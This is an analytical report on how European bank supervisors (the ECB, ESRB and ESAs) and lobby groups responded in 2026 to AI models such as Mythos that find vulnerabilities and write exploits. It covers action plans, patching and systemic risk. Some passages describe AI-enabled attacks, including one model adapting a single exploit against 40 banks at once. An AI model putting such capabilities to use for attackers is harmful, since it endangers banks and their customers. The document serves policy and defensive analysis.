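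Anthropic said in May that most Glasswing members had each found hundreds of high-severity or critical flaws within a month, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One member, Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These figures come mostly from companies that write large amounts of software, so a typical bank would probably find fewer flaws in its own code.

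Mythos also helped one member bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The case shows that the model could help a bank's defenders in other ways, though a weaker model might also have noticed the fraud.

A bank that used Mythos to find flaws would also need people to patch them, which was the job of Bank of America's 1,000 contractors. Patching lagged behind discovery when Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Maintainers usually get 90 days to patch a flaw, so it was still early, but some had already asked Anthropic to slow down. A euro-area bank with a long queue of patches would have gained little from Mythos until it had more people to install them.

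The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that those without Mythos were missing much. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. His criticism of the secrecy was fair in May. But Epoch AI found that Mythos raises fewer false alarms, which saves a bank a lot of checking even if other models can find the same flaws.

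Euro-area banks also benefited from Glasswing without being members. When Microsoft, Cisco or the Linux developers fix a flaw that Mythos found, every bank that installs the patch is safer. But Glasswing members were unlikely to search the software that a euro-area bank had written for itself, so the lack of access hurt most there. Attackers can rarely study such software from outside, but an intruder who has already broken in might be able to.

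Euro-area banks also lost time. US banks could start searching for flaws with Mythos in April, about four months before GLM-5.3 made somewhat similar abilities available to anyone, including attackers. BBVA could start in May with OpenAI's model. Banks that had neither could use weaker public models, which probably missed some of the harder flaws. For most of them this was a disadvantage, but a smaller one than slow patching.

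## What did the ECB require in its letter of July 2026?

On 7 July 2026, Claudia Buch sent the chief executives of all significant banks the letter that Elderson had announced in June. She told them to fix the technology weaknesses that supervisors had already found and to submit an action plan by 31 October. The ECB published the letter, giving euro-area banks a single official document like the one British banks had received in May.

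Buch wrote that banks' management bodies bore the main responsibility and might have to rethink their technology investments, staffing and how much technology risk they would tolerate.

### Buch's diagnosis

Buch wrote that new AI models could find vulnerabilities and produce working exploits at unprecedented speed, which left banks less time to respond. She did not name Mythos or Anthropic, and called the change a long-term shift rather than "a risk tied to any single tool". This was sensible because Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 by then, and Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 five weeks later, so a plan aimed at Mythos Preview would have been out of date before the deadline.

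She also wrote that the models greatly increased the speed and scale of existing risks rather than creating entirely new ones. For a single bank this is largely right, because the defences against an exploit are mostly the same whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The argument also allowed the ECB to rely on existing law. This view is weaker for the financial system as a whole, where many attacks at once could do a kind of damage that occasional attacks never did. The ESRB published a warning about that danger on the same day.

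### Old findings first

Buch's most immediate demand was that banks deal "without delay" with technology and security findings still open from on-site inspections, targeted reviews and the 2024 stress test. She argued that an unresolved weakness becomes more dangerous as attackers get faster.

Suppose a 2024 inspection found that a bank's server inventory was incomplete, and the bank agreed to complete it over three years. That schedule may have been acceptable when attackers needed weeks to exploit a new flaw, but it is hard to defend now that they may need only hours.

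In June, banks had still not resolved more than a quarter of the stress-test findings. On 2 July, Buch told the European Parliament that the stress test, inspections and penetration tests had all revealed weaknesses in essential security measures (*Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*, 2026). She listed the scanning, access, hardening and segmentation problems from the 2025 SREP, as well as IT change management, which banks need to install patches safely.

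Buch wanted the findings resolved "without delay" but set no new deadlines for individual findings. Some take years to resolve, especially those that involve replacing an old system. This requirement may still have been the most useful part of the letter, because the findings were specific to each bank and supervisors had already documented them. A bank could hardly argue that it needed more time to study the problem.

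### What had to be in the action plan

Each bank first had to assess how the new threats affected it. The plan had to set out concrete measures, the resources for them, who was responsible and when each measure would be finished. Buch wanted the plan to build on the bank's existing cyber strategy and to cover urgent repairs and longer-term changes.

A sentence such as "we will accelerate patching" would therefore not have been enough. An adequate entry might say that the head of infrastructure will cut the time for patching internet-facing systems from 14 days to three by the end of March, with six more testers and a budget of €2 million. (These figures are invented.)

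Buch set no such targets herself. The letter contains no maximum number of days for installing a patch, no minimum budget and no template for the plan. This leaves room for banks with very different systems, but it also lets a bank choose targets that it can easily meet. The ECB planned to compare all the plans, which should help it spot, for example, a bank that gives itself 30 days to install urgent patches when most promise to do so within five.

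The Joint Supervisory Teams were to discuss the plans with their banks and monitor progress. The ECB also promised to share its conclusions from the comparison with all significant banks, which would let them learn from each other without having to describe their weaknesses in front of 300 people. It said it might organise further events or workshops.

*ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reported on the letter under a headline about fixing AI cyber gaps by 31 October, but only the plan was due by then. Banks had 116 days to write it, and some of the repairs would take far longer. That timetable looks slow next to Elderson's warning that the clock was ticking, but Buch also expected banks to take "immediate and proactive measures", so they were not supposed to wait for the plan before starting work.

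### The six focus areas

The annex lists suggested actions for each of four short-term areas and two structural ones. The examples below are invented to show what these actions could mean in practice.

**Attack surfaces.** A bank's attack surface is every point where an attacker could try to get in. Buch suggested that banks start with an inventory, including open-source components and suppliers' software, and then reduce and constantly monitor whatever is reachable from the internet. For example, a bank that scans its own internet addresses might find a forgotten test version of its customer login page and a network connection to a supplier whose contract ended two years ago. It could switch both off the same day, without waiting for a patch. Repairs should begin with systems at the edge of the network, then move to the cloud and internal systems, starting with critical ones. Buch added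 that attacks can also start inside the bank, so systems that outsiders cannot reach are still at risk.

**Vulnerabilities and patches.** Banks should prepare for more patches, more often, and have enough staff to handle them. For example, a bank whose change committee meets weekly could create a faster route for urgent fixes to internet-facing systems. Automated tests would run overnight, a manager on duty would approve the change, and staff could undo it if something broke. If a supplier runs the system, the bank should also write the faster schedule into the contract.

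Buch was more cautious than Elderson had been in May about using AI to find flaws. She suggested that banks use AI tools "where appropriate", after thoroughly assessing their benefits and risks, and with human oversight. Her caution is understandable, since a tool that can search a bank's code for flaws also produces a list that attackers could use. But a bank that spends three months on the assessment loses much of the benefit of starting early.

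**Monitoring and detection.** A bank that cannot patch in time needs to detect intruders. The only action the ECB lists in this area is better monitoring of logs, network traffic and similar signs. For example, if a program that normally reads 200 customer records a night suddenly copies 50,000, a bank that watches its access logs can lock the program's account within minutes, while one that reviews them weekly might not notice for days. The heading also mentions AI-enabled defences, but the suggestions on AI tools are under other headings.

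**Governance, money, training and suppliers** are mostly matters for the board. For example, directors might learn that the bank missed its own deadline for 40% of critical patches because only two people know how to test the payment system. They could then pay for more testers, set a stricter limit and ask for a monthly report on it. Buch also wanted training to fit people's roles, and she reminded banks that they remain fully accountable for services they outsource. A bank could ask its cloud provider how quickly it installed the last ten critical patches, and demand evidence.

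**Defence in depth and old systems.** Buch told banks to assume that attackers will get past the outer defences. She recommended dividing up networks and using "zero trust", which means continually checking every user, device and program, even those already inside the network. For example, a bank might have a mortgage system that runs on an operating system that its maker no longer updates. Until the bank can replace the mortgage system, it can put it in a separate part of the network, let only two other programs connect to it and require a second proof of identity from every administrator.

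The letter says banks should rehearse fast, large-scale attacks, including ones that use zero-days or disable a cloud service. For example, staff could assume that attackers have encrypted both the main database and the online backup, then restore payments from an offline copy and time how long it takes. Buch also encouraged banks to share information about flaws, threats and fixes through trusted channels.

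At the end of the annex, Buch suggested that banks consider whether their wider appetite for risk is still appropriate, including their policies for granting new loans. She did not elaborate, but she may have meant that a company with poor cybersecurity is now a riskier borrower, because an attack could stop its business and leave it unable to repay.

### How binding was the letter?

The ESRB's press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) said that the letter set out supervisory expectations. This was more precise than press and legal commentary, which made the letter sound like an order. Pape's article used the word "order", and A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) told banks that "compliance with the letter" was an immediate priority.

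The force of each request depends on its legal basis. DORA requires banks to manage technology risk, test systems and control outsourcing, regardless of the letter. The requests about suppliers have a particularly firm basis because DORA prescribes terms for banks' contracts with technology providers, as Linklaters (2026) noted.

The legal status of the action plan is less clear-cut. Buch called on banks to prepare it "in line with" DORA's requirements, but the ECB itself chose the deadline and the six areas. The suggested actions in the annex have the least legal force, since Buch offered them "for consideration". For example, a bank's plan had to cover how it protects its network from the inside, but the bank could choose something other than zero trust.

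Some open findings come from decisions that were already binding on the bank, while others are recommendations. The letter made ignoring a recommendation harder to defend, but it did not make recommendations legally binding.

Buch mentioned no penalty for a late or poor plan. The Joint Supervisory Team would most likely first raise the problem with the bank and ask it to improve the plan. If the bank still did too little, the ECB could give it a worse score in the SREP, impose a specific measure, or issue a binding decision with a deadline and penalty payments, as it had done over climate risk. It would presumably have to base such a decision on a DORA duty or on a weakness at that particular bank, and skipping one of the suggestions in the annex would probably not be enough.

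In the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro-area finance ministers in November, Buch wrote that the ECB escalates its measures when it has relevant findings, to make sure banks fix them in time. The passage was about credit and other financial risks, and it describes the ECB's general approach. It is not evidence that the ECB had threatened anyone over an action plan.

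### The ESRB's warning

The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. Its General Board rated systemic cyber risk "severe" in June, up from "elevated" in March. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) adds that the same flaw could hit many banks at once, a danger that no bank can remove with an action plan.

Suppose 40 banks use payment software containing the same open-source component, and an attacker uses an AI model to find a flaw in it. Building a separate attack for each bank used to take a lot of work, but the attacker can now have the model adapt one exploit to all 40 and run the attacks on the same night.

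Each bank notices something wrong and disconnects its payment system to keep the intruder from getting further. This is sensible for each bank, but it means 40 banks stop sending payments at the same time. Companies that were expecting money cannot pay their own bills. Banks the attacker never touched do not receive the funds they were counting on. Customers do not know which banks are safe, and some move their deposits.

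The ESRB explained in the longer note behind the warning that the number of banks affected depends largely on how widely banks use the product. It was most worried about payment, clearing and settlement systems, which banks cannot easily replace.

Shared software can make simultaneous outages far more likely, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose each of 110 banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in any month. If the outages are independent, about one bank has an outage in an average month, and the chance that ten or more do in the same month is roughly one in five million. Suppose instead that all 110 use the same product, and the only risk is a 1% chance each month of an attack that takes them all down. Each bank's risk and the average number of outages are unchanged, but the chance that at least ten banks go down together rises to one in 100.

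Real banks fall between the two cases because they use different versions of a product, set it up differently and patch at different times. A supervisor who looks only at individual banks would see no difference between the cases, which is why the ESRB treated AI as more than a problem for each bank's security team.

Repairs carry the same danger. If many banks cut back on testing and rushed to install the same faulty patch, their systems could fail at the same time without any attack.

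The note also describes three hypothetical scenarios. In the worst one, a hostile state obtains a powerful model and attacks payment and settlement systems rather than the military and energy targets that intelligence services expect. It also spreads disinformation to frighten the public, then leaks the model so that criminals can join the attack. The ESRB attached no probability to this scenario, which is useful for planning an exercise but is not a forecast.

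Some of the ESRB's language was stronger than the evidence. Its warning described models that can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, but the best public tests used simulated networks without active defenders. In footnotes to its note, the ESRB conceded that there was little data on real-world use and that "fully automated" did not mean a model handled the entire attack on its own. The note also reported that US export controls had effectively halted Project Glasswing, although Anthropic had said Mythos Preview remained available.

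### Whom did the ESRB address?

The warning was "of a general nature" and did not single out any institution or country. Most of it was for public authorities. The ESRB wanted central banks and supervisors to take AI into account in their policies, give cyber risk enough priority and make sure boards were committed and had planned and funded a response. It also called on public and private operators to review their security, particularly with payment and settlement systems in mind. It set no deadline and prescribed no specific measures, but planned to reassess the risk every quarter.

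Financial supervisors have little or no power over most of the AI companies, software makers and open-source developers whose help the ESRB considered necessary.

The ESRB also asked for measures to give the EU timely access to new models, and warned against arrangements that helped only certain kinds of institutions or certain countries. The European Commission responded to the same problem in an action plan. According to Linklaters, the Commission and ENISA promised to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how AI companies can give European organisations access. Such guidance can make access easier to arrange, but Anthropic or the US government could still refuse it.

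Buch cited the ESRB's warning as a reason for banks to act, and the ESRB cited her letter as an example of what authorities were doing. The ECB's president also chairs the ESRB, so the warning is not really independent support for the letter. The text of the warning that the ESRB adopted on 25 June already mentions the 31 October deadline. Unless someone updated it before publication, the ECB had decided on the date within a month of its meeting with banks.

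### The European Supervisory Authorities

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are three EU agencies that draft detailed rules for banks, insurers and securities markets. On 7 July the ESAs (2026) backed the ESRB's warning, urged financial firms to adapt their defences and invited national supervisors to take the new threat into account. This extended the message to insurers, investment firms and smaller banks, none of which had received Buch's letter.

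The ESAs followed with a fuller statement on 31 July, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). They repeated Buch's demand about open findings almost word for word and said that other supervisors might set similar expectations. They also listed examples, which they said created no new requirements.

Some of these examples are more specific than the ECB's. The ESAs suggested automatic patching for high-risk systems, eventually including backup systems, which a bank can easily overlook because they aren't in daily use. But the ESAs wanted a bank to decide beforehand which patches qualify, test them automatically and be able to reverse them. They also advised firms to keep their source code secret, since a model can search leaked code for flaws.

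The ESAs also oversee the technology providers that are critical to the financial sector. They had begun asking these companies how they were handling the new risks and planned to cover them in their 2027 examinations. This is a more promising way to influence a large cloud company than questionnaires from 110 separate banks, though 2027 is rather late for a danger that the ESRB had already called severe.

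### What AFME asked for

Banks had been asking for short-term relief in return. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), the lobby group that wanted supervisors to tolerate more downtime, held an online discussion with ECB officials on 12 May. On 26 May, the day of the ECB's meeting with banks, AFME sent the ECB a letter that set out its requests and thanked the ECB for having offered to consider such relief. By AFME's account, then, the ECB was open to the idea two weeks before the meeting.

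| What AFME wanted | What Buch's letter offered |
| --- | --- |
| Delay on-site inspections | Possible changes, case by case |
| Delay threat-led penetration tests | No mention |
| Cancel the IT Risk Questionnaire | Postponement from September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Accept more downtime for patching | No direct answer |
| Limit supervisors' requests to aggregate information about flaws | No answer |
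| Give assurance that the ECB's own systems are secure | No answer |
| Put pressure on critical providers and other sectors | Only a request that banks check their own suppliers |
| Allow firms to patch a flaw before disclosing it | No answer, and the ECB could not change the law itself |

The ECB uses the questionnaire each year to collect information about banks' technology risks. AFME wanted the ECB to cancel the "June 2026" edition, while Buch referred to a September deadline. They probably meant the same edition, which the ECB may have planned to send out in June and collect in September, but neither explained the difference.

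Buch also offered banks some relief that was not on AFME's list. They might be able to postpone work on older recommendations if it was unrelated to the six focus areas but took up much of the same technology-risk staff's time. This makes her demand about open findings easier to meet. For example, a bank should fix an incomplete server inventory right away, but it might get more time to rewrite the documentation for an internal reporting system.

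Penetration tests are the most obvious omission. Buch wrote that the ECB would consider adjusting "other supervisory activities" and gave inspections and in-depth reviews as examples, so a bank could still ask to delay a penetration test. But DORA requires the tests, and the ECB may have wanted to avoid implying that they were optional.

### Downtime and secrecy

The request about downtime was probably the most important of those Buch did not answer. Suppose a bank takes its payment app offline for two hours each time it installs patches. Moving from monthly to weekly patching would raise its downtime from 24 hours a year to 104. A supervisor who looked only at availability would conclude that the bank had become less reliable, even though it was better protected.

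AFME therefore asked the ECB to teach its Joint Supervisory Teams to accept such changes. Buch told banks to patch quickly "while maintaining operational stability", and to review their own tolerance limits in view of more frequent patching. A bank could take this as permission to plan for more downtime, but she did not promise that supervisors would accept it. Banks still do not know whether supervisors will treat an outage caused by a rushed patch as a failure or as the result of a reasonable decision. This uncertainty encourages them to patch slowly, because customers and supervisors notice an outage at once, while an unpatched flaw may never cause visible harm.

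The ECB could have reduced the uncertainty with a simple rule, for instance that it would not criticise short, planned and announced interruptions for urgent security fixes. One argument against such a rule is that banks might use it to excuse outages caused by poor preparation.

In a public position paper, AFME asked the ECB to tell banks about any new flexibility privately, because a public announcement might undermine confidence in the financial system. Joint Supervisory Teams may have given banks assurances in private, so the lack of an answer in the letter does not prove that the ECB refused.

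AFME wanted supervisors to ask for totals instead of details about individual flaws. It was lobbying lawmakers to change DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, so that firms could patch a flaw before disclosing anything about it, even to a regulator. It also wanted to end the duty to notify customers at the same time as the authorities, arguing that frequent notices would alarm the public even when no data had been stolen.

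The concern about details is reasonable, because a supervisor that collects lists of unpatched flaws from 110 banks becomes a very attractive target for attackers. The action plans pose a milder version of the same risk, since together they describe where the euro area's largest banks are weak. AFME had asked for assurance about the ECB's own security, but Buch's letter gave none.

Telling regulators nothing until a flaw is patched would be much harder to justify. If a bank discovers that attackers are exploiting a flaw in widely used software, and the maker needs six weeks to fix it, other banks could spend those six weeks exposed without knowing it. This is the situation that worried the ESRB. Supervisors don't need every technical detail, but they need to know which product is affected so that they can warn others. Buch's annex gave some support to this view by encouraging banks to share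 information about flaws through secure channels.

### The case for and against relief

The best argument for relief is that inspections and repairs need the same people. If an inspection occupies six of a bank's 30 security specialists for eight weeks, the bank loses a fifth of the team's capacity during that time. AFME argued that postponing such work would free specialists immediately "with limited impact to regulatory objectives".

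That is believable for the questionnaire, which only gathers information. It is doubtful for inspections and penetration tests, which had revealed many of the weaknesses that Buch wanted banks to repair. An action plan is a bank's own account of its problems, so it will leave out any weakness the bank does not know about. If the ECB postponed most inspections and tests, it would have to rely on these accounts just when mistakes had become more damaging.

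Like Elderson, Buch pointed to banks' strong profits, telling the European Parliament that banks were paying out around half of their profits. This is a good answer to a bank that says it cannot afford better security, but it doesn't address a current shortage of specialists.

The ECB's compromise was sensible on the whole. It postponed a form for all banks and chose to judge inspections case by case, so it could delay one at a bank busy with urgent repairs and go ahead at a bank with serious unanswered questions. But these decisions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ECB treated similar banks alike, or whether the banks that complained most got the most relief.

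The immediate relief was also smaller than it looked, because the ECB postponed a September questionnaire but added an action plan due in October. Writing the plan should have been more useful than filling in the questionnaire, but many of the same people probably had to do the work.

### Smaller banks

Relief helps smaller banks more because, according to the ESRB, the cost of dealing with regulators does not shrink with a bank's size. If a questionnaire takes 300 hours at any bank, each person in a team of 100 specialists spends three hours on it, while each person in a team of ten spends 30.

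Buch's letter made no formal distinction between large and small significant banks, giving them all the same deadline and six areas. DORA does allow for differences, and the ESAs stressed in their July statement that a "one-size-fits-all approach" would be neither proportionate nor efficient. In their examples, a small firm might begin with basic automated scans, while a large one might use AI to look for flaws continuously.

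The argument against being lenient with small banks is that attackers look for weak targets. In the mildest of the ESRB's three scenarios, criminals concentrate on smaller banks and other lightly defended firms. Most of the banks lose little money, but customers start moving their deposits to larger competitors for fear that their own bank will be next. The ESRB also warned that the least protected firm could affect the stability of the whole financial system, for example if an attacker used a small bank to reach a shared payment service.

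It makes sense to give small banks shorter forms and simpler tools, but not more time to patch a public login page, because an exploit works just as quickly against them. Shared services could also help, and the ESRB suggested extending existing industry initiatives so that institutions could respond together instead of each paying for everything alone.

The letter did not apply to the smaller banks that national authorities supervise. A&O Shearman expected the German supervisor BaFin and its counterparts elsewhere to make similar demands of these banks, and advised the banks to start comparing their defences with the six areas without waiting to be told.

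## What have banks and supervisors done since the letter?

Banks had to send their action plans to their Joint Supervisory Teams by 31 October 2026, and five weeks later the ECB was still assessing them. Neither the number of plans nor any verdict on their quality is publicly known. The best public evidence on banks' defences therefore comes from the ECB's annual review, but the ECB had probably finished most of that review before the plans arrived.

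### The action plans

On 9 November, Buch told euro-area finance ministers that the ECB was assessing the plans to find areas for improvement and would share good practices with banks. The ECB's written overview for that meeting does not mention how many banks had sent a plan.

Buch spoke about the plans again on 7 December, the date of the ECB speech *The future of money and finance in Europe* (2026). She said the ECB was still assessing them and would share its findings with the banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). There is no sign that many banks missed the deadline.

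Five weeks is a short time to review about 110 plans. A Joint Supervisory Team can start checking its own bank's plan on the day it arrives. For example, if an inspection found that the bank had no working offline backup, the team can see at once whether the plan deals with this. Comparing banks takes longer, because the ECB needs all the plans first and each bank used its own format.

The wait for supervisors' feedback does little harm at a bank that began its repairs in July, but it could seriously delay repairs at one that wants the feedback before it hires anyone. If such a bank gets its feedback in January and needs four months to recruit (a hypothetical but realistic figure), the new staff start in May 2027, a year after the ECB's meeting.

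EconoTimes expects the feedback to tell banks whether their responses meet supervisory expectations or need more work. In her milder overview for the ministers, Buch said supervisors' role was to raise awareness, set expectations and share information, and she did not mention what would happen to a bank with a poor plan. The ECB will probably give banks both general advice, which it may publish, and individual criticism, which it will keep confidential.

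### Technology risk in the 2026 review

The ECB published the results of its 2026 SREP on 19 November. The review covered 108 banks, according to Banca d'Italia's *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026). Walker reports that the review found cyber and ICT deficiencies at 92% of banks, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores.

The 92% figure sounds worse than it is, because a deficiency can be anything from an outdated document to a backup that does not work, and supervisors who look closely at a large bank's technology will nearly always find one. If all the banks with poor scores also had deficiencies, about 20 banks had deficiencies that did not lead to a poor score.

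The scores are more informative because they account for severity. On the SREP's scale, 4 is the worst score, so "poor" presumably means 3 or 4. A score depends on both how much risk a bank faces and how well the bank controls it. For example, a bank with a dozen old core systems inherited from mergers may score worse than a bank with one modern system, even if the first bank has a better security team. Poor scores are still a fair warning, since attackers can exploit a weak system whatever the cause of the weakness, but they don't show that 80 banks are badly run.

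It also doesn't show that banks got worse in 2026. The average ICT score was already 3.03 in 2025. Scores are whole numbers, so at least 52% of banks must have scored 3 or 4 that year, and the share would be that low only if all of them scored 4 and every other bank scored 2. The true share was probably much higher, perhaps as high as in 2026. A score can also rise when the threat grows and the bank's defences stay the same, which is roughly what happened after April.

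### Did the review take the plans into account?

The ECB published the results 19 days after the plans were due. Ten days before publication, it had told ministers that it was still assessing the plans.

The review also takes months. Supervisors generally start with data from the end of the previous year and add what they learn from inspections and other work. They then score the bank, compare it with similar banks and write a draft decision. The bank can comment on the draft before the ECB adopts it. A plan arriving at the end of October would have been too late for nearly all of these steps.

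The exact cut-off date for the 2026 scores is not publicly known, and it may differ between types of information. The results are best read as describing banks around the time of Buch's letter, so they cannot show whether the letter worked. But they do help in judging the plans. If a bank scores 4 for ICT risk and its plan lists only minor gaps, either the score or the plan is wrong, and the Joint Supervisory Team should find out which.

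The 2027 review's scores will be the first that could fully reflect the plans. If the ECB keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish them in November 2027, about 18 months after the meeting. The postponed IT Risk Questionnaire, due in February, should supply some evidence before then, although banks fill it in themselves.

### Fewer new orders

In response to the 2026 findings, the ECB imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks, and the number of these measures fell by about 50% from the year before, according to trend's *EZB* (2026), which carried a report by the Austrian news agency APA. Operational risk, the category that includes cybersecurity, accounted for 12% of the new measures.

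The share rose slightly from 2025, but the number fell. The ECB's figures for 2025 imply about 350 new measures in total, so halving them leaves about 175.

| | 2025 review | 2026 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New qualitative measures (estimate) | 350 | 175 |
| Share on credit risk | 40% | 33% |
| Share on operational risk | 10% | 12% |
| Measures on operational risk (estimate) | 35 | 21 |

If each measure went to one bank, 21 measures could have reached at most about a fifth of the 99 banks with deficiencies. The number of new measures fell by about 30% in the 2025 review, and in 2026 the ECB issued about a third as many as in 2024.

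This is surprising in the year of Mythos, but there are good explanations other than indifference. The ECB had told banks in July to deal with old findings first, and a new measure about a weakness that a bank has already promised to fix would add little. Some of the other categories also affect technology. trend reports that internal governance accounted for 24% of the measures, and that the measures focused partly on the effectiveness of boards and on how well banks collect and report risk data. A bank whose board does not understand its computer systems might get a governance measure when the underlying problem is technical.

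A less comforting explanation is that supervisors also have limited time. They had 110 action plans to read in the autumn, and someone has to check that banks comply with each new measure. The ECB said it was giving higher priority to material weaknesses and serious concerns. It promised to follow up severe and persistent deficiencies promptly and to take enforcement action if banks did not fix them.

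The promise of enforcement is firmer than Buch's July letter, which mentioned no penalties. But it applies to all kinds of deficiencies, and the ECB is not known to have taken enforcement action against a bank over AI-related threats.

The ECB (2026) announced that it was keeping capital requirements "broadly stable" for 2027. The overall requirement and guidance for the highest-quality capital is 11.3% of risk-weighted assets, up from 11.2%, according to *trend*. So the poor technology scores did not noticeably raise requirements across the sector, though they may have done so for individual banks. This fits Elderson's view that capital offers little protection against hackers.

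### The priorities for 2027 to 2029

The ECB published two new supervisory priorities on the same day as the review: resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks, and operational resilience with robust ICT capabilities. The second covers threats from new technology and the systems banks use to report their risks.

The priorities have changed little from the previous year. Management Solutions' *Supervisory Priorities for 2026* shows that operational resilience and ICT were already prominent in the 2026–28 priorities. It listed digital strategies as a separate aim, whereas the new priorities treat them as part of operational resilience. This makes sense for AI, because a bank that buys an AI tool to serve its customers also gives attackers a new target.

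The most relevant addition is a warning that the ECB will ask banks with unresolved material shortcomings to step up their efforts to fix them. This makes Buch's demand about old findings, which she had made in a single letter, part of a three-year programme. The summary on the ECB's *Priorities & risks* page refers to rapid technological advances and growing cyber threats, made worse by geopolitical tensions. It does not single out frontier AI models.

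The general wording of the two priorities gives outsiders little to check. Neither contains a number, such as the share of old findings that banks should close by 2028. One of the simplest ways for the ECB to show whether its letter had an effect would be to update the figure Elderson gave in June for the stress-test findings.

The ECB uses the priorities to plan its work and assign staff, and they feed into the following year's SREP. A Joint Supervisory Team choosing between inspecting a bank's patching and reviewing its mortgage lending in 2027 could cite the priorities to justify either, since sound credit standards come under the other priority. The ECB can change its priorities at any time, which is useful when new AI models appear every few months.

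### What causes major incidents?

The ECB's attention to attackers contrasts with its own finding that malicious acts made up only a small share of major incidents. That finding comes from *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, an ECB study from November 2026, which also traced about one in five incidents to outside providers. The study appears to be the source of the EconoTimes figure that third-party providers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks.

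If few of the cyber incidents were malicious, most must have been other failures, such as a faulty update, a broken server or a mistake by staff. The term "cyber incident" is misleading here because most people would take it to mean an attack.

"Involved" is also broader than "caused". If a bank misconfigures a database that it rents from a cloud company, the cloud company is involved, but the bank made the mistake. This matters for policy because stricter contracts with suppliers would prevent only the incidents that suppliers cause.

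The 20% share of incidents involving outside providers doesn't show how many banks a single provider's failure can affect. If banks file 100 reports and 20 involve providers, ten of those 20 could come from ten banks hit by the same cloud outage. EconoTimes adds that many of the providers are based outside the EU.

Given the low share of malicious acts, the ECB may be preparing banks for the wrong danger. Faster patching is the clearest example, because it can prevent attacks but cause more outages.

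Suppose a bank has six major incidents over several years, five from faulty changes and one from an attack. If it doubles the number of changes it makes to patch faster, and its error rate stays the same, it can expect ten incidents from faulty changes over the same length of time. Its total would rise from six to ten even if the faster patching prevented every attack.

The bank could still be better off, for either of two reasons:

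- The attack might have done more damage than the five additional outages together. This is plausible, since staff can usually undo a faulty update within hours, while an attacker may destroy backups, steal money or publish customers' data.
- Attacks might be about to become more common. If the bank would otherwise have suffered six attacks instead of one, it would have had 11 incidents without the faster patching and ten with it.

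The second reason is the ECB's main argument, and past incidents can't settle it. Most of the available data comes from before Mythos, when attacks were harder to carry out. A low share of attacks in those years is weak evidence about 2027, when anyone will be able to download a model that builds exploits.

The data supports a change of emphasis. A bank that patches faster should spend at least as much on testing and on ways to undo a bad change, or it may cause more harm than it prevents. Banks should also put measures that help with both attacks and accidents ahead of those that help only with attacks, such as tools that only detect intruders. An offline backup is useful whether a criminal encrypted the database or an administrator deleted it. A complete inventory helps the bank find vulnerable servers and see which services will stop when a server breaks.

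The ECB's policy addresses operational failures as well as cyberattacks. Buch's letter asked banks to keep operations stable and to rehearse the loss of a cloud service, and the new priorities cover operational resilience in general. But most of the urgent public discussion since May has been about attackers. If boards respond by moving money from maintenance to threat detection, they will be protecting their banks against attacks at the expense of preventing operational failures, which are more common.

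### What individual banks have done

Banks say little in public about their defences. The clearest recent example in Europe is HSBC. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that the bank's technology teams would set aside non-mandatory system changes to concentrate on cybersecurity. HSBC is based in London, and the ECB supervises only its continental European arm in Paris, not the whole group.

Pausing optional work directly eases the shortage of staff and testing capacity. Suppose a bank can test 120 changes a month and normally uses 70 of those tests for new features and other optional work. If it pauses that work, it can test 120 patches a month instead of 50 without hiring anyone. With fewer unrelated changes, staff also have fewer possible causes to check when something breaks. Using 1,000 contractors, as Bank of America did, was a much more expensive way to install more patches.

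The drawback is that after three months the bank in this example has put off 210 optional changes, and it will have to test them all at some point. Some may also be important for security in the long run. Replacing an old system, for example, would make the bank easier to defend but is rarely mandatory in any given month, so a strict pause could delay it. The risk of such delays depends largely on what HSBC counts as mandatory.

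HSBC's pause seems a little less dramatic given its timing. Many banks restrict changes in December anyway, because payments peak before Christmas and accountants need stable systems at year-end. A pause lasting well into 2027 would be a much stronger sign that HSBC had changed its priorities.

HSBC was also reacting to threats other than models that find software flaws. EconoTimes mentions evolving threats to cryptography, the methods that keep data secret and prove who sent a message. If such a method turns out to be weak, fixing the problem can take far more work than an ordinary patch, because the bank may have to replace the method in every program that uses it and agree on a new one with the other banks it exchanges messages with.

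Dutch banks have reportedly sped up their security programmes as well. The ECB wanted this kind of response, but it is hard to assess without figures. A bank can move a deadline from 2028 to 2027 on paper without adding any staff. Better evidence would be how many days banks now take to patch their internet-facing systems, compared with the spring.

More than 90% of the banks the ECB supervises use AI, and 85% use generative AI, which produces text, code or images. These figures do not show whether banks use AI to search their own code for vulnerabilities. In the overview for finance ministers, the ECB gave fraud detection, credit assessment, document analysis and customer services as examples of how banks use AI, but did not mention such searches.

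### Has an AI-assisted attack hit a euro-area bank?

As of early December 2026, no serious AI-assisted attack on a euro-area bank has been publicly confirmed. Buch's November overview for finance ministers did not mention one. The European Banking Authority put "rising cyber threats" in the title of its autumn announcement, *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026). Its summary describes banks as resilient, with strong capital, liquidity and profits, and calls for vigilance about operational threats.

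The lack of a confirmed case is mildly reassuring, because banks would struggle to hide an attack that stopped payments for several days. If AI had already made such attacks common, customers would have noticed.

The lack of public reports is much weaker evidence that no smaller attacks have happened. Banks report incidents to their supervisors confidentially and have little reason to disclose a break-in that customers never noticed. An intruder may also stay hidden for months before doing any damage.

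Even a bank that finds an intruder may not be able to tell whether AI was involved, because an exploit written by a model can look the same as one written by a person. An attacker who tries 40 different ways into a network within a few minutes may be using AI, but ordinary automated tools are fast too.

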